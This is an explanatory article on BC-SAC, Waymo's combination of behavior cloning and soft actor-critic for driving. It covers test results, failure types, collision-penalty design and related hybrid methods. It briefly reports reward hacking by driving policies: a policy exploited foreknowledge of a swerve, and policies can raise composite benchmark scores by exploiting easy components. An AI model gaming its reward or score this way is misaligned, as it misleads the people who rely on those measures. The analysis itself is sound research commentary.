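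Suppose waiting behind the van and going around it are equally safe, and the recorded driver went around. A margin loss on Q would still lower the value of waiting, so Q would no longer estimate only future penalties. BC-SAC avoids this by applying the copying loss only to the actor.

*Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) also applies an imitation term to the policy. Its method, DAPG, trained a simulated robot hand to move a ball, open a door, hammer a nail and reposition a pen, with 25 demonstrations for each task. DAPG starts with BC, but the cloned policies usually failed on their own. For example, they often picked up the hammer but seldom swung it near the nail. DAPG then improves the policies with reinforcement learning, using an extra term that keeps raising the probability of the demonstrated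 actions.

On the ball task, the method reached a 90% success rate after the equivalent of 5.8 hours of robot time. Reinforcement learning without demonstrations took 98 hours, even with a reward carefully designed to guide it toward the solution. Rajeswaran and colleagues also found that the movements looked more human and worked better with objects of a different size or mass.

DAPG gradually reduces the weight on imitation by multiplying it by 0.95 at each iteration. After the 52 iterations of the ball task, that factor has fallen to about 7% of its starting value. Rajeswaran and colleagues reason that the demonstrations are at least as good as the policy's own actions at first, but would limit the policy once it performs as well as they do. Reducing imitation makes sense when the reward fully describes success, as it does when the task is to drive a nail all the way into a board. BC-SAC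 keeps its imitation weight fixed. Its penalties don't measure progress, comfort or driving etiquette, so without imitation, little in the training would preserve these qualities.

The formula closest to BC-SAC's comes from Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They took TD3, an actor-critic method similar to SAC, and added a BC term to the actor's objective:

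λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)².

π(s) is the single action the policy chooses, and the squared difference measures how far that action is from the recorded one. Because λ multiplies Q, a larger λ means less copying, the opposite of its effect in BC-SAC. The change takes one line of code and, with rescaled inputs, matched more elaborate methods on simulated control tasks in less than half the running time.

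TD3+BC, by contrast, uses copying to limit the harm from critic errors. It is an offline reinforcement learning method, so it trains on a fixed data set and never tries out its own actions. If the critic overestimates an action missing from the data, no crash will correct the error, so the policy has to stay close to recorded behavior. Fujimoto and Gu found that all the offline methods they tested, including their own, had some episodes that were far worse than average. They suspect the cause is the inability to act during training, a weakness BC shares. BC-SAC's policy does act during training, so the outcomes can correct its critic's overestimates, and copying can serve mainly to keep the driving humanlike.

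SAC had already been paired with BC. Fujimoto and Gu name a 2020 SAC-plus-BC baseline by Nair and colleagues as the work most similar to theirs. Lu and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, they were the first to combine imitation and reinforcement learning in autonomous driving using large amounts of real human driving data. BC-SAC had more than 100,000 miles of city driving to learn from, compared with DAPG's 25 demonstrations per task. Its short reward and single added term also leave fewer parts to tune.

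Later driving research has reused this combination. *V-Max* (2025), an open framework for training driving policies, includes its own implementation of BC-SAC for comparison with other methods. *DAP* (2025), a planner that chooses from a fixed vocabulary of short trajectories, refines its policy with a SAC loss plus λ times a BC loss. Unlike BC-SAC, which weights all recorded actions equally in its imitation term, *DAP* gives more weight to a human action when the critic scores it above what the policy would typically do.

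## How much safer did BC-SAC drive in Waymo's tests?

BC-SAC crashed or left the road in 2.59% of the hardest scenes in Waymo's tests, compared with 4.21% for the best policy trained by imitation alone. But in driving not selected for difficulty, the imitation policy failed slightly less often and covered more distance.

### The test

Lu and colleagues split their more than 100,000 miles of San Francisco recordings into 10-second segments, with 6.4 million for training and 10,000 for testing. They kept each vehicle's recordings from a given day in the same set, so no test segment came from the same day's drive as a training segment.

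This unfiltered collection is called All. For the harder sets, the team used Waymo's difficulty classifier to score another 4 million segments from a different period and kept the hardest 1%, 10% and 50%.

| Set | Training segments | Test segments |
|---|---|---|
| Top1 | 40,000 | 1,200 |
| Top10 | 400,000 | 19,000 |
| Top50 | 2 million | 66,000 |
| All | 6.4 million | 10,000 |

The researchers trained BC, MGAIL, SAC and BC-SAC on each of All, Top10 and Top1. They trained each of these 12 combinations with three random seeds, which vary chance elements of training such as the network's starting weights. This produced 36 policies, and they tested every combination on all four test sets under log replay.

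A segment counts as a failure if, at any step, the car's outline overlaps another object or extends beyond the drivable surface on the map. A light scrape and a head-on crash count the same, and running a red light counts only if the car also collides with something or leaves the road. The team also measured the route progress ratio, which is the distance the policy travels along the route divided by the distance the human travelled.

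### Where the 38% comes from

Lu and colleagues focus on the policies trained on Top10, which did best overall. The table shows their average failure rate on each test set and their route progress on All.

| Method | Top1 | Top10 | Top50 | All | Route progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 5.79% | 3.45% | 2.71% | 3.64% | 98.1% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.20% | 2.45% | 96.6% |
| SAC | 4.33% | 4.11% | 3.66% | 5.60% | 71.1% |
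| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.01% | 1.76% | 2.81% | 87.6% |

The headline figures come from the Top1 column, where BC-SAC's 2.59% is 38% lower than MGAIL's 4.21% and 40% lower than SAC's 4.33%. BC-SAC's figure is 55% lower than plain BC's, but MGAIL is the fairer comparison because it is the stronger imitation method.

At these rates, BC-SAC failed in about 31 of the 1,200 test segments, MGAIL in 51, SAC in 52 and BC in 69. The 38% reduction from MGAIL to BC-SAC is therefore about 20 segments. The count also varied between training seeds, with a standard deviation of about 11 segments for MGAIL and 4 for BC-SAC. The gap is larger than this variation, but three seeds and a few dozen failures are too few to estimate the size of the improvement very precisely.

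BC-SAC's advantage over MGAIL is smaller on the larger test sets, at 22% on Top10 and 20% on Top50. On both, the difference between the averages is about as large as the standard deviation across MGAIL's seeds. Still, BC-SAC had the lowest average failure rate on Top1, Top10 and Top50 with each of the three training sets. These nine comparisons share a lot of data, but such a consistent result is unlikely to be due to chance.

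The choice of training data changes the headline figure a good deal. This table shows failure rates on the Top1 test set only.

| Training set | BC | MGAIL | SAC | BC-SAC | Cut from MGAIL to BC-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9.74% | 7.28% | 5.29% | 3.72% | 49% |
| Top10 | 5.79% | 4.21% | 4.33% | 2.59% | 38% |
| Top1 | 7.66% | 4.24% | 4.15% | 3.61% | 15% |

Training on Top10 instead of All cut BC's and MGAIL's failures by about 41% and 42%, but SAC's by only 18%. This fits the argument that rare scenes have too little weight in an imitation loss. SAC depends less on the choice of training set, presumably because it can learn from any crash or near miss in the simulator, including those it causes on easy streets.

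Training MGAIL on harder scenes reduced its failures about as much as switching to BC-SAC did. MGAIL trained on Top10 failed in 4.21% of the hardest segments, compared with 3.72% for BC-SAC trained on everything. Combining hard scenes with penalties gave the lowest failure rate.

When trained on only the 40,000 segments of Top1, BC-SAC has a smaller and less certain lead, because its failure rate varied by 0.87 percentage points between seeds. The smaller training set worsened plain BC's performance most. Plain BC failed more often in every test than it did when trained on Top10, even on the hardest scenes, which it had specialized in.

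### Ordinary driving

On the unfiltered test set, BC-SAC failed in about 2.81% of segments and MGAIL in about 2.45%, a difference about as large as the variation between seeds. The gap was clearer when both methods trained on the All dataset, where BC-SAC failed in 3.35% of segments and MGAIL in 2.48%. Adding penalties this way therefore helped most in the hardest driving and may have made ordinary driving slightly worse.

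The All test set comes from a separate collection and, with 10,000 segments, is far too small to contain the 66,000 in Top50. Methods can be compared within a column, but a difference between Top50 and All may reflect different recordings as well as different difficulty. This may help explain why BC-SAC failed more often on All (2.81%) than on the hardest 1% of scenes.

Different recordings may not fully explain the results. Among the policies trained on All, BC and MGAIL failed less often on the All test set than on Top50, while SAC and BC-SAC failed more often. Lu and colleagues don't explain this. Training on penalties may introduce behaviors, such as unnecessary braking, that cause failures on easy streets too.

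BC-SAC also covered less distance than the human or MGAIL. If the human drove 80 meters in a 10-second segment, then at the average progress ratios MGAIL would cover about 77 meters, BC-SAC 70 and SAC 57. A car that covers less road has fewer chances to hit something, so part of BC-SAC's lower failure rate could come from driving more slowly.

Dividing each failure rate by the distance covered roughly corrects for slower driving. On All, BC-SAC fails about 15% more often than MGAIL per segment, but about 26% more often for the same distance. The paper gives no progress ratios for Top1. If the ratios from All held there, the 38% cut in failure rate would shrink to about 32%, so slower driving would explain only a small part of the improvement.

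The lost distance may come partly from the training scenes. BC-SAC averaged 95.3% progress when trained on All, and it still failed less often on Top1 than any other method did with any training set. But its progress varied by 8.6 percentage points between seeds, so some of those policies probably drove much more slowly than others. Lu and colleagues also added a small reward for progress, which recovered distance without a major loss of safety.

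All four methods failed far more often than the recorded drivers. When Bronstein and colleagues replayed the human drives in their earlier project, at most 0.31% of segments had a collision or off-road event, about a ninth of BC-SAC's failure rate on All. The test segments were different, and log replay favors the human. Even so, failing in 2.81% of 10-second segments means a failure about every six minutes, far too often for a car without further safeguards.

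### Were the baselines comparable?

SAC is the closest match to BC-SAC. It used the same networks, reward and training settings, and lacked only the imitation updates. Even this comparison slightly favors BC-SAC, because Lu and colleagues chose the settings by trying many combinations on BC-SAC, in a grid search, and then reused them for SAC. SAC might have done better with settings chosen for it.

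The imitation baselines differ from BC-SAC in more ways. BC chooses from a grid of 217 actions, which makes small corrections harder than BC-SAC's continuous range does. However, the grid can represent two sensible choices at once, which BC-SAC's single bell curve can't. BC also trained on batches four times as large. It is hard to say which method these differences helped more.

The MGAIL baseline followed the network design and settings of the earlier Waymo planner. That planner's policy had a recurrent layer, which carries information from one time step to the next, and modeled its actions as a mixture of eight bell curves. Its best version also combined the adversarial loss with a BC loss. Lu and colleagues call their baseline only "MGAIL", so it may not have included the BC loss.

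The doubt matters because the extra BC loss helped a lot in the earlier project. There, MGAIL with the BC loss collided in 0.77% of unselected segments and went off-road in 0.37%, so its failure rate was at most 1.14%, much lower than MGAIL's 2.48% in the BC-SAC tests. But when Bronstein and colleagues later trained the same kind of policy for their work on difficulty, its collision and off-road rates added up to 2.19% on another unselected test set. The test data evidently makes a large difference, so the low figure from the earlier project doesn't prove that Lu and colleagues used a weak baseline.

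### How the policies failed

Lu and colleagues sorted 80 failures from Top1 and Top10 into six types, 40 for BC-SAC and 40 for MGAIL. Because both samples are the same size, the counts show each type's share of a method's failures, but not how often it happened. To estimate that, the last two columns below apply those shares to the 31 BC-SAC and 51 MGAIL failures on Top1. These estimates are rough because the sample also included scenes from Top10.

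| Type of failure | BC-SAC, of 40 | MGAIL, of 40 | BC-SAC, per 1,200 segments | MGAIL, per 1,200 segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clips an object beside it while moving | 8 | 16 | 6 | 20 |
| Drives into another vehicle | 7 | 8 | 5 | 10 |
| Leaves the road | 2 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Runs a red light and collides | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Enters another lane wrongly and collides | 7 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Diverges from the recording, and another road user hits it | 15 | 6 | 12 | 8 |

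By this estimate, BC-SAC hit about 14 fewer objects than MGAIL in 1,200 segments and left the road about 8 fewer times. Together, those reductions slightly exceed the overall difference of 20 failures. Collisions and leaving the road are also the errors that the two penalties address most directly.

Seven of BC-SAC's 40 failures involved bad lane use, in which the car moved into the wrong lane or merged badly and then collided. MGAIL had no failures of this type. The samples are small, but this difference is harder to attribute to chance than the difference in clipping.

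A plausible explanation is that the reward doesn't penalize crossing a lane marking, and a car that moves into the next lane to get away from a parked van immediately raises its reward. An oncoming vehicle lowers the reward only when it is less than a meter away, although the critic can learn to predict this. MGAIL's discriminator, by contrast, should classify driving in the wrong lane as unlike a human's. BC-SAC learns traffic rules from the demonstrations, as Lu and colleagues point out, but its reward includes no term for them.

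In 15 of the 40 BC-SAC failures, the largest group, another road user hit the car after it had diverged from the recording. Under log replay, a following car does not brake when the policy drives more slowly than the human did. In the 80-meter example, BC-SAC ends up 10 meters behind the human's position, and a vehicle that had followed the human closely may already be there.

Lu and colleagues regard most of these collisions as an indirect result of BC-SAC's driving. Leaving them out would raise the estimated reduction on Top1 from 38% to about 55%. But that would overstate BC-SAC's safety if some of them happened because it hesitated in a way that would also surprise a real driver. The simulation can't separate those cases from collisions that an attentive driver behind would have avoided.

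### Three scenes

Lu and colleagues illustrate the differences with three scenes, chosen as cases where BC-SAC did better. In the first, MGAIL hits a person getting out of a double-parked car, while BC-SAC leaves enough room. In the second, MGAIL leaves too little clearance and hits an oncoming vehicle.

In the third scene, SAC slows down in an intersection, and the vehicle behind runs into it. BC-SAC keeps a suitable speed and gets through. SAC's reward doesn't encourage it to keep moving, and the vehicle behind follows its recorded motion without reacting to SAC. Stopping there on a real road would probably cause some confusion, but not necessarily a crash.

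### What practice, penalties and copying each add

Comparing BC with MGAIL gives some idea of what closed-loop training adds, since both learn only from demonstrations but MGAIL also practices in the simulator. On Top1, MGAIL's failure rate was 27% lower than BC's, but their networks and action choices also differed. The earlier Waymo project by Bronstein and colleagues is a cleaner test because it used the same network for both and changed only the training losses. In that project, closed-loop training cut the collision rate by about three quarters, but the off-road rate barely changed (0.75% for BC and 0.77% for MGAIL).

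*V-Max* directly tested how well policies recover from small disturbances by adding random shifts to the car's path during the first ten steps of each scene. The share of scenes completed without a failure fell from 84.6% to 35.2% for BC and from 97.4% to 94.5% for SAC. SAC had both a reward and closed-loop practice, so the test doesn't separate their effects, but BC's large drop is what covariate shift predicts.

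The effect of the penalties is harder to isolate. MGAIL and BC-SAC both train in closed loop, but BC-SAC also replaces the adversarial loss with BC and uses a different network and range of actions. Lu and colleagues did not test MGAIL with the same two penalties, a comparison that would have shown their effect more clearly. The types of failure are probably better evidence than the 38%. Clipping and leaving the road became less common, as expected from the penalties, but some errors that the reward doesn't cover did not.

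Among the policies trained on Top10, BC's failure rate more than doubled between Top50 and the harder Top1 scenes (from 2.71% to 5.79%), and MGAIL's nearly doubled. SAC's rose only from 3.66% to 4.33%. BC-SAC's rose by about half, but it started from the lowest rate. Policies trained with penalties seem to be less sensitive to difficult scenes, though SAC failed often enough on easier ones to lose much of that advantage.

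SAC and BC-SAC used the same network and reward, so comparing them shows most clearly what demonstrations add to penalties. The demonstrations cut failures by 40% on Top1 and by 50% on All, and raised route progress from 71% to 88%. SAC also chose extreme steering and acceleration much more often than the recorded drivers did, which produced swerves and abrupt changes of speed. BC-SAC's mix of actions was much closer to the drivers'. The demonstrations made the policy safer as well as more natural, at least with a reward this limited.

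### BC-SAC and other hybrids outside Waymo's test

Results from another implementation suggest that BC-SAC's advantage over SAC depends on the reward and tuning. *V-Max* compares its own versions of the methods on Waymo's public driving data, again with replayed traffic.

| Method | Collisions | Off-road | Route progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 13.14% | 6.92% | 86.9% |
| SAC | 1.74% | 0.74% | 169.0% |
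| BC-SAC | 2.16% | 1.04% | 159.6% |

Here plain SAC did slightly better than the hybrid, but each method's figures come from the best of three seeds, so a gap this small may not mean much. The developers also focused their tuning on SAC and say BC probably did badly because they tuned it little. Waymo's test instead used settings that came from tuning BC-SAC.

The reward may matter even more. The framework's standard reward for SAC includes a bonus for moving along the route, so the policy doesn't need demonstrations to learn to keep going. With a reward that only penalized collisions, leaving the road and running red lights, SAC's progress in the same framework was 78.7%, similar to the 71.1% in Waymo's test. The demonstrations may therefore have helped BC-SAC partly by giving it an incentive to move. They still helped somewhat in the *V-Max* test, where BC-SAC kept an acceptable time margin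 before a possible collision in 95.2% of scenes, compared with 92.5% for SAC.

A hybrid from the robotaxi company Zoox did much better than BC-SAC on ordinary driving. In *Scaling Is All You Need*, Harmel, Paras and colleagues (2023) first trained a policy with BC, then refined it with reinforcement learning on a reward that also included progress. They trained their largest model on 6,000 hours of San Francisco driving and 2.5 billion simulated steps. It failed in 0.88% of 10,000 randomly chosen segments and covered 120.8% of the human driver's distance.

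Harmel and colleagues report a 64% cut in failures compared with the best earlier result, MGAIL's 2.45% on All. Compared with BC-SAC's 2.81%, the cut would be 69%. They built their test set by the same procedure as Waymo's, but from their own recordings, and used a different simulator. The starting points were also very different, since their BC policy failed in 19.85% of segments and Waymo's in 3.64%.

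The researchers also chose the final version of the policy by its failure rate on the test set itself, which they checked every 20 million steps. Picking the best of about 125 versions makes the result look somewhat better than it would on new segments. This is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as that between 0.88% and 2.81%, though differences in the data and the simulator might explain more of it.

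## How large should a collision penalty be, and what can it get wrong?

A collision penalty has to outweigh what the policy gains by taking a risk, but if it is too large, the policy may stop driving. BC-SAC's penalty is 1 point for every step in contact with another road user. This value is arbitrary, and its effect depends on the rest of the training objective.

### What each part of BC-SAC's reward does

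Lu and colleagues tested several alternatives using a tenth of the Top10 training data. They compared the graded penalties with all-or-nothing ones, which provide no signal before contact. They also shifted weight between the collision and off-road terms while keeping the total at 2, and tested the one-meter margins and the weight on imitation.

The balance of weights matters most in a tight gap. Suppose the double-parked van leaves the car 0.7 meters to spare. The table applies BC-SAC's formulas to a single step and lists the collision weight first.

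| Position of the car | Weights 1 and 1 | Weights 1.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0.5 and 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m from the van, 0.3 m inside the road edge | −1.3 | −1.25 | −1.35 |
| Touching the van, 0.7 m inside the edge | −1.3 | −1.65 | −0.95 |
| 1 m from the van, 0.3 m past the edge | −1.3 | −0.65 | −1.95 |

With equal weights, all three positions score the same. Each centimeter the car moves away from the van brings it a centimeter closer to the road edge, so the changes in the two penalties cancel out. Putting more weight on collisions makes leaving the road score best, while more weight on the road edge favors scraping the van. In a gap this narrow, the policy has to learn from the human drivers how to pass without hitting the van or leaving the road.

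With smaller margins of 0.3 meters, the clean pass would incur no penalty. But the collision margin determines how much room the car leaves and also always equals the penalty at contact, so the penalty for touching the van would drop from 1 to 0.3 per step.

A small reward for progress recovered some of BC-SAC's lost distance, but Lu and colleagues found that a large one made the policy perform worse. A large reward presumably outweighs the expected penalty for scraping another vehicle while squeezing past it.

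### The exchange rate between crashing and arriving

Once a reward includes something for arriving, it also fixes how much crash risk an arrival is worth. Suppose the car behind the van can either wait, which earns nothing, or dash around it. A successful dash earns G, a crash costs C, and the probability of a crash is p. The dash has the higher expected return if

(1 − p)G − pC > 0, or p < G / (G + C).

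With a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a crash, the dash has a positive expected reward whenever the crash risk is below 50%. *Threat-guided Policy-aware Scene Perturbation for Safe Autonomous Driving with Online Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Ou et al., 2026) trained a policy in the simulator GPUDrive with +0.5 for the goal and −3.5 for a collision. If we ignore the simulator's other reward terms, that threshold falls to 12.5%, but few drivers would pull out at a risk close to that.

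The break-even point matters in scenes where safety and arrival conflict. In most scenes, a safe action also reaches the goal, so the policy gains nothing by risking a collision, and the break-even point does not predict the overall crash rate. On the driving benchmark NAVSIM v2, Hu and colleagues' policy avoided at-fault collisions in 99.8% of the original scenes and 96.7% of the harder, synthesized ones.

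It also depends on the value of waiting. Hu and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99. If the car could wait 30 steps and then reach the goal safely, waiting would be worth 0.5 × 0.99³⁰, or 0.37, and the dash would be better only if the collision risk were below about 3.3%.

The same reward also determines how heavily a collision counts relative to leaving the road. It subtracts 3.5 only once for a collision, because the simulator then removes the car. It subtracts 0.75 for every step the car is off the road, so five steps off the road carry a larger total penalty than a collision.

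### What published rewards implied

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examines 10 of them closely. It also develops eight sanity checks for reward functions. Failing any of the first four indicates a flaw, and failing any of the other four is a warning.

| Check | Example from driving |
|---|---|
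| Unsafe reward shaping (rewarding a way of driving instead of its outcome) | A penalty for changing lanes discourages moving away from an erratic pedestrian |
| Wrong order of preference | A drive that crashes halfway scores higher than staying parked |
| Wrong risk tolerance | Driving scores higher than staying parked even at a very high crash rate |
| Loopholes | A car drives in circles to collect the same progress reward repeatedly |
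| Missing outcomes | Without a term for passenger comfort, harsh acceleration costs nothing |
| Double counting | A collision penalty and a repair-cost penalty both cover damage to the car |
| Trial-and-error design | Designers adjust the reward until one algorithm's policy looks satisfactory |
| Incomplete description | A paper omits the discount factor or the conditions that end a drive |

Thirteen of the 19 papers used reward shaping. This definition of shaping includes penalties for getting close to other vehicles, so it would also include BC-SAC's one-meter collision margin. All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error.

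Knox and colleagues could calculate the value of a crash for nine of the ten rewards they examined closely. In seven of them, a car that crashed halfway to its destination scored higher than one that stayed parked. For example, the original reward of the CARLA simulator gave 1 point per meter travelled and, by their calculation, subtracted only 0.00002 points for total collision damage, as much as the car earned by driving 0.02 millimeters. On a 1-kilometer trip, crashing halfway earned 501 points and staying parked earned 0.

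The other two rewards ranked crashes correctly but still tolerated a lot of risk. Isele and colleagues' 2018 reward for crossing intersections gave −10 for a collision, +1 for reaching the goal and −0.01 for each time step. Including the time penalty, a crash halfway across scored −10.1, a successful crossing 0.8, and waiting until time ran out −1. Crossing therefore had a higher expected reward than waiting whenever the crash risk was below 16.5%. If waiting had scored 0, that threshold would have been 7.3%, so the small penalty for waiting more than doubled the acceptable risk.

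A crossing was about 20 meters long, so a risk of 16.5% equals one crash every 0.11 kilometers. The most cautious of the nine rewards, from the 2019 system LeTS-Drive, broke even at one crash every 1.02 kilometers.

Knox and colleagues estimated how often drunk 16- and 17-year-old American drivers crash by multiplying the risk from crash statistics for that age group by 37. This implies roughly one crash per 2,000 kilometers for drunk teenagers and one per 75,000 for sober ones. Driving would still score higher than staying parked under the LeTS-Drive reward at a crash rate 2,000 times that of the drunk teenagers.

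These figures are rough because Knox and colleagues had to assume some trip lengths and left out discounting, and because police reports miss many minor scrapes that a simulator counts. These limitations seem unlikely to close a gap of several orders of magnitude. For a 1-kilometer trip, a reward that broke even at the sober teenagers' crash rate would need a collision penalty about 75,000 times the reward for arriving. With Hu and colleagues' goal reward of +0.5, the penalty would be about −37,500 instead of −3.5.

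Designers can't take the penalty's size from safety standards such as ISO 26262, which, according to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), don't define safety in a form that can be used in a reward. Some researchers scale the penalty with the car's speed at impact, which at least separates a scrape from a severe crash.

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so a one-in-a-million risk of a death would cost $11.60, which a designer could weigh against the cost of fuel or repairs. Other outcomes are harder to price. For example, passengers may find late braking frightening even when it is safe, and Knox and colleagues don't settle how to measure that fear.

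### Stopping to stay safe

A very large penalty can also prevent a policy from learning to drive. Suppose an untrained policy crashes in 20% of its attempts to pass the van. Under Hu and colleagues' reward, passing is better than stopping only if the policy crashes in fewer than 12.5% of attempts. The policy therefore does better by stopping, and once it stops, it gets no more practice at passing. BC-SAC's penalties, used alone, have the same effect at any size because they include no reward for arriving.

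Knox and colleagues acknowledge this risk but don't think it justifies a lenient reward. They suggest starting from a good policy, or starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. Imitation is an obvious way to get a good starting policy. At a crash rate of 20%, driving beats stopping only if the penalty is less than 4 times the reward for arriving. At 5%, the limit is 19 times, still far below 75,000, so the penalty would have to keep rising during training. Knox and colleagues left it to later work to show that a policy can learn from a reward that passes their checks.

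Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *CorrectionPlanner*, deal with over-caution in the reward itself. Their planner trains first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, with a single reward for each drive:

- if there is no collision, the distance covered relative to the human's, up to a maximum of 1
- if there is a collision, −1

The reward includes progress because progress conflicts with collision avoidance more than most other measures do, and a planner may drive very slowly to avoid crashing. A car that crashes gets no credit for the progress it made, so one that hits something after 90% of the route gets −1. If the reward simply added progress and the collision penalty, that car would get −0.1.

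But the collision penalty is still lenient relative to the reward for progress. Driving at full speed has a higher expected reward than not moving if the crash risk is below 50%, and a higher expected reward than a slower, perfectly safe drive that covers 90% of the distance if the risk is below 5%.

The test results show how little this reward favors safety at the margin. In simulated Waymo scenes, a version trained only by imitation collided in 2.34% of drives and made 95.77% of the human's progress, while CorrectionPlanner collided in 1.68% and made 94.23%. With these averages, the reward formula gives almost the same score to both planners, about 0.912 for imitation and 0.910 for CorrectionPlanner, even though Guo and colleagues consider the lost progress acceptable for the added safety.

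Most of the safety gain came from a separate check that runs while the car drives. The planner proposes its next half-second of movement, and a second network, the collision critic, estimates whether that movement will lead to a crash within the next few seconds. If the estimate is above a threshold, the planner proposes another movement, taking its rejected proposals into account. Without this check, the same planner collided in 2.20% of drives.

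Setting the threshold also involves a tradeoff between avoiding collisions and reaching the destination. The table shows results with up to five corrections per step.

| Threshold | Collisions the critic detects | Alarms that are correct | Collision rate | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 93% | 21% | 1.47% | 77.5% |
| 0.75 | 74% | 68% | 1.68% | 94.2% |
| 0.80 | 31% | 87% | 2.00% | 94.7% |

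Lowering the threshold from 0.75 to 0.70 prevented about one more collision in every 480 drives but reduced progress by nearly 17 percentage points. At 0.70, four out of five alarms were false, and the car kept correcting its driving in response to them. At 0.80, the critic missed most collisions and detected the rest only about a second ahead, which left little time to react.

### When a higher score means worse driving

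More elaborate rewards add terms for comfort, time to collision and traffic rules. Some developers use a benchmark's overall score as the reward. NAVSIM's original score, for example, combines collisions, staying on the drivable area, time to collision, comfort and progress. Yang and colleagues warn that a policy can raise such a score by exploiting an easy component without driving better overall. Designers usually set the weights by hand and don't always report their gating rules, under which one serious failure cancels the credit for everything else.

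Suppose a drive with a collision scores 0 and any other drive scores the average of its progress and comfort. A policy that avoids collisions in 98% of drives, and scores 90 for progress and 80 for comfort in those drives, averages 83.3 overall. After more training, comfort rises to 90, but the policy now avoids collisions in only 96% of drives. Its overall score rises to 86.4 even though it crashes twice as often. Scoring collisions as 0 doesn't prevent this, because the gain from smoother driving in the other 96% of drives is larger than the loss from the extra crashes.

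A survey by Yang and colleagues also gives reason to be cautious about overall scores. It includes results for three planners on both the original NAVSIM test, in which the policy plans once and gets no feedback, and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with reactive traffic.

| Planner | NAVSIM score | Bench2Drive success rate |
|---|---|---|
| EvaDrive | 94.9 | 40.45% |
| DriveDPO | 90.0 | 30.62% |
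| AutoVLA | 89.1 | 57.73% |

Of the three planners, the one with the lowest NAVSIM score had the highest success rate in closed loop, so a high overall score is weak evidence of good driving. Because the planners have different designs, the comparison can't establish why the two rankings differ. The higher-scoring planners may have exploited easy components of the score, but there are other possible reasons.

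Yang and colleagues recommend analyzing gains component by component. Guo and colleagues did this on nuPlan, where CorrectionPlanner scored 91.22 and the imitation-trained baseline SMART scored 90.03. The higher score reflected safer driving in this case, since the collision rate fell from 2.70% to 2.04%. Progress and time on the drivable area declined very slightly.

### Does imitation let the reward stay simple?

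Lu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a good general reward for driving, and say BC-SAC can "side-step" the problem by leaving everything except safety to imitation. They present this simplicity as one of the hybrid's main advantages.

The evidence supports using demonstrations to teach driving conventions, since adding them to the same penalties made the driving much more human-like. Demonstrations can replace many of the terms that Knox and colleagues criticize, such as rewards for staying in the center of the lane or penalties for changing lanes. Human drivers follow these habits when they make sense and break them when they don't, which is hard to capture in a fixed rule.

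However, imitation does not determine how much crash risk the policy should accept. In the earlier example, BC-SAC's policy went around the van 36% of the time. With the same recordings but both penalties ten times larger, the critic would value going around at 20 points below waiting, instead of 2, and the policy would go around about 4% of the time.

Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged in ordinary reinforcement learning, but changes it in BC-SAC because the imitation and entropy terms stay the same size. So a designer who uses only two simple penalties still has to decide how large to make them relative to the imitation weight.

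The recordings also show choices that were reasonable for the drivers who made them. Most drivers went around the van because they could do it safely. A policy that fails in 2.59% of the hardest scenes may face a much higher risk doing the same, and the imitation loss does not account for that difference.

Larger penalties can only partly correct this. The imitation loss grows without limit as the probability of a recorded action approaches zero, so the policy can never rule out something that human drivers often did. With penalties ten times larger, SAC alone would go around the van about twice in a billion attempts, while BC-SAC would still do so about once in 25.

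## What other ways of combining imitation with penalties work?

BC-SAC trains its driving network on demonstrations and penalties at the same time, with a fixed weight on imitation. Other researchers have used demonstrations to train separate driving styles, to initialize the policy, to define part of the reward, or to train a planner that reinforcement learning then corrects. These choices affect how easily a penalty can correct bad driving behavior and how human-like the driving remains afterward.

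### Choosing between imitated styles

A timid driver waits behind a double-parked van, while an aggressive one goes around it. A single policy trained on both may do something in between, so *Reinforcement Learning based Control of Imitative Policies for Near-Accident Driving* (Cao, Bıyık and colleagues, 2020) trains one imitation policy on aggressive driving and another on timid driving. It then uses reinforcement learning to train a higher-level policy that only decides which of the two drives for the next few time steps.

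They argue that small differences matter a lot just before an accident. If an oncoming car is slightly faster than expected, the right action changes from turning to stopping. A single network tends to respond smoothly to such differences, while a switch between two policies can change the car's behavior abruptly.

The reward is a small penalty for each time step and a very large one for a collision. It doesn't need terms for smooth steering because both styles already steer smoothly. Learning is easier because the higher-level policy chooses between two options instead of from a continuous range of steering and acceleration. But the higher-level policy can't produce a maneuver that neither style contains. In one scenario, even the timid policy could not always avoid a crash.

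Cao and colleagues tested five scenarios, including a car ahead that stops abruptly and an oncoming car that cuts into the lane. In the CARLA simulator, the switching policy collided less often than a single policy trained on both styles. It collided about as rarely as the timid policy but finished sooner. In a survey, 49 people preferred its driving in the merging scenario.

The setup somewhat favored switching, because the team balanced the time and collision penalties so that neither style would be best throughout. In four of the five scenarios, the demonstrations came from hand-coded rules rather than people. In a simpler simulator, the policy also learned to slow down before the other car swerved, presumably because it had learned when to expect the swerve. The researchers call this reward hacking.

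### Copying in closed loop

BC-SAC's imitation term covers only states that human drivers reached. *Learning Realistic Traffic Agents in Closed-loop* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) removes this limitation with Reinforcing Traffic Rules (RTR), a method designed to control the other vehicles in a simulator.

In RTR, the policy drives every vehicle in a recorded scene. The imitation loss adds up the distances between each simulated vehicle and its recorded position at the same moment, so a car that drifts off its recorded path is pulled back toward it. Because the simulator's bicycle model is differentiable, training can also use a late error to correct an earlier steering action.

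In RTR, Zhang and colleagues aim to make driving as human-like as possible while keeping the expected reward at least 0. Each collision or off-road event gives a reward of −1, so only a policy with no such events can meet this constraint. Lu and colleagues had suggested an explicit constraint of this kind as future work for BC-SAC. In practice, however, RTR multiplies the reward by a fixed weight and combines it with the imitation loss, so human-likeness can outweigh the penalty here too.

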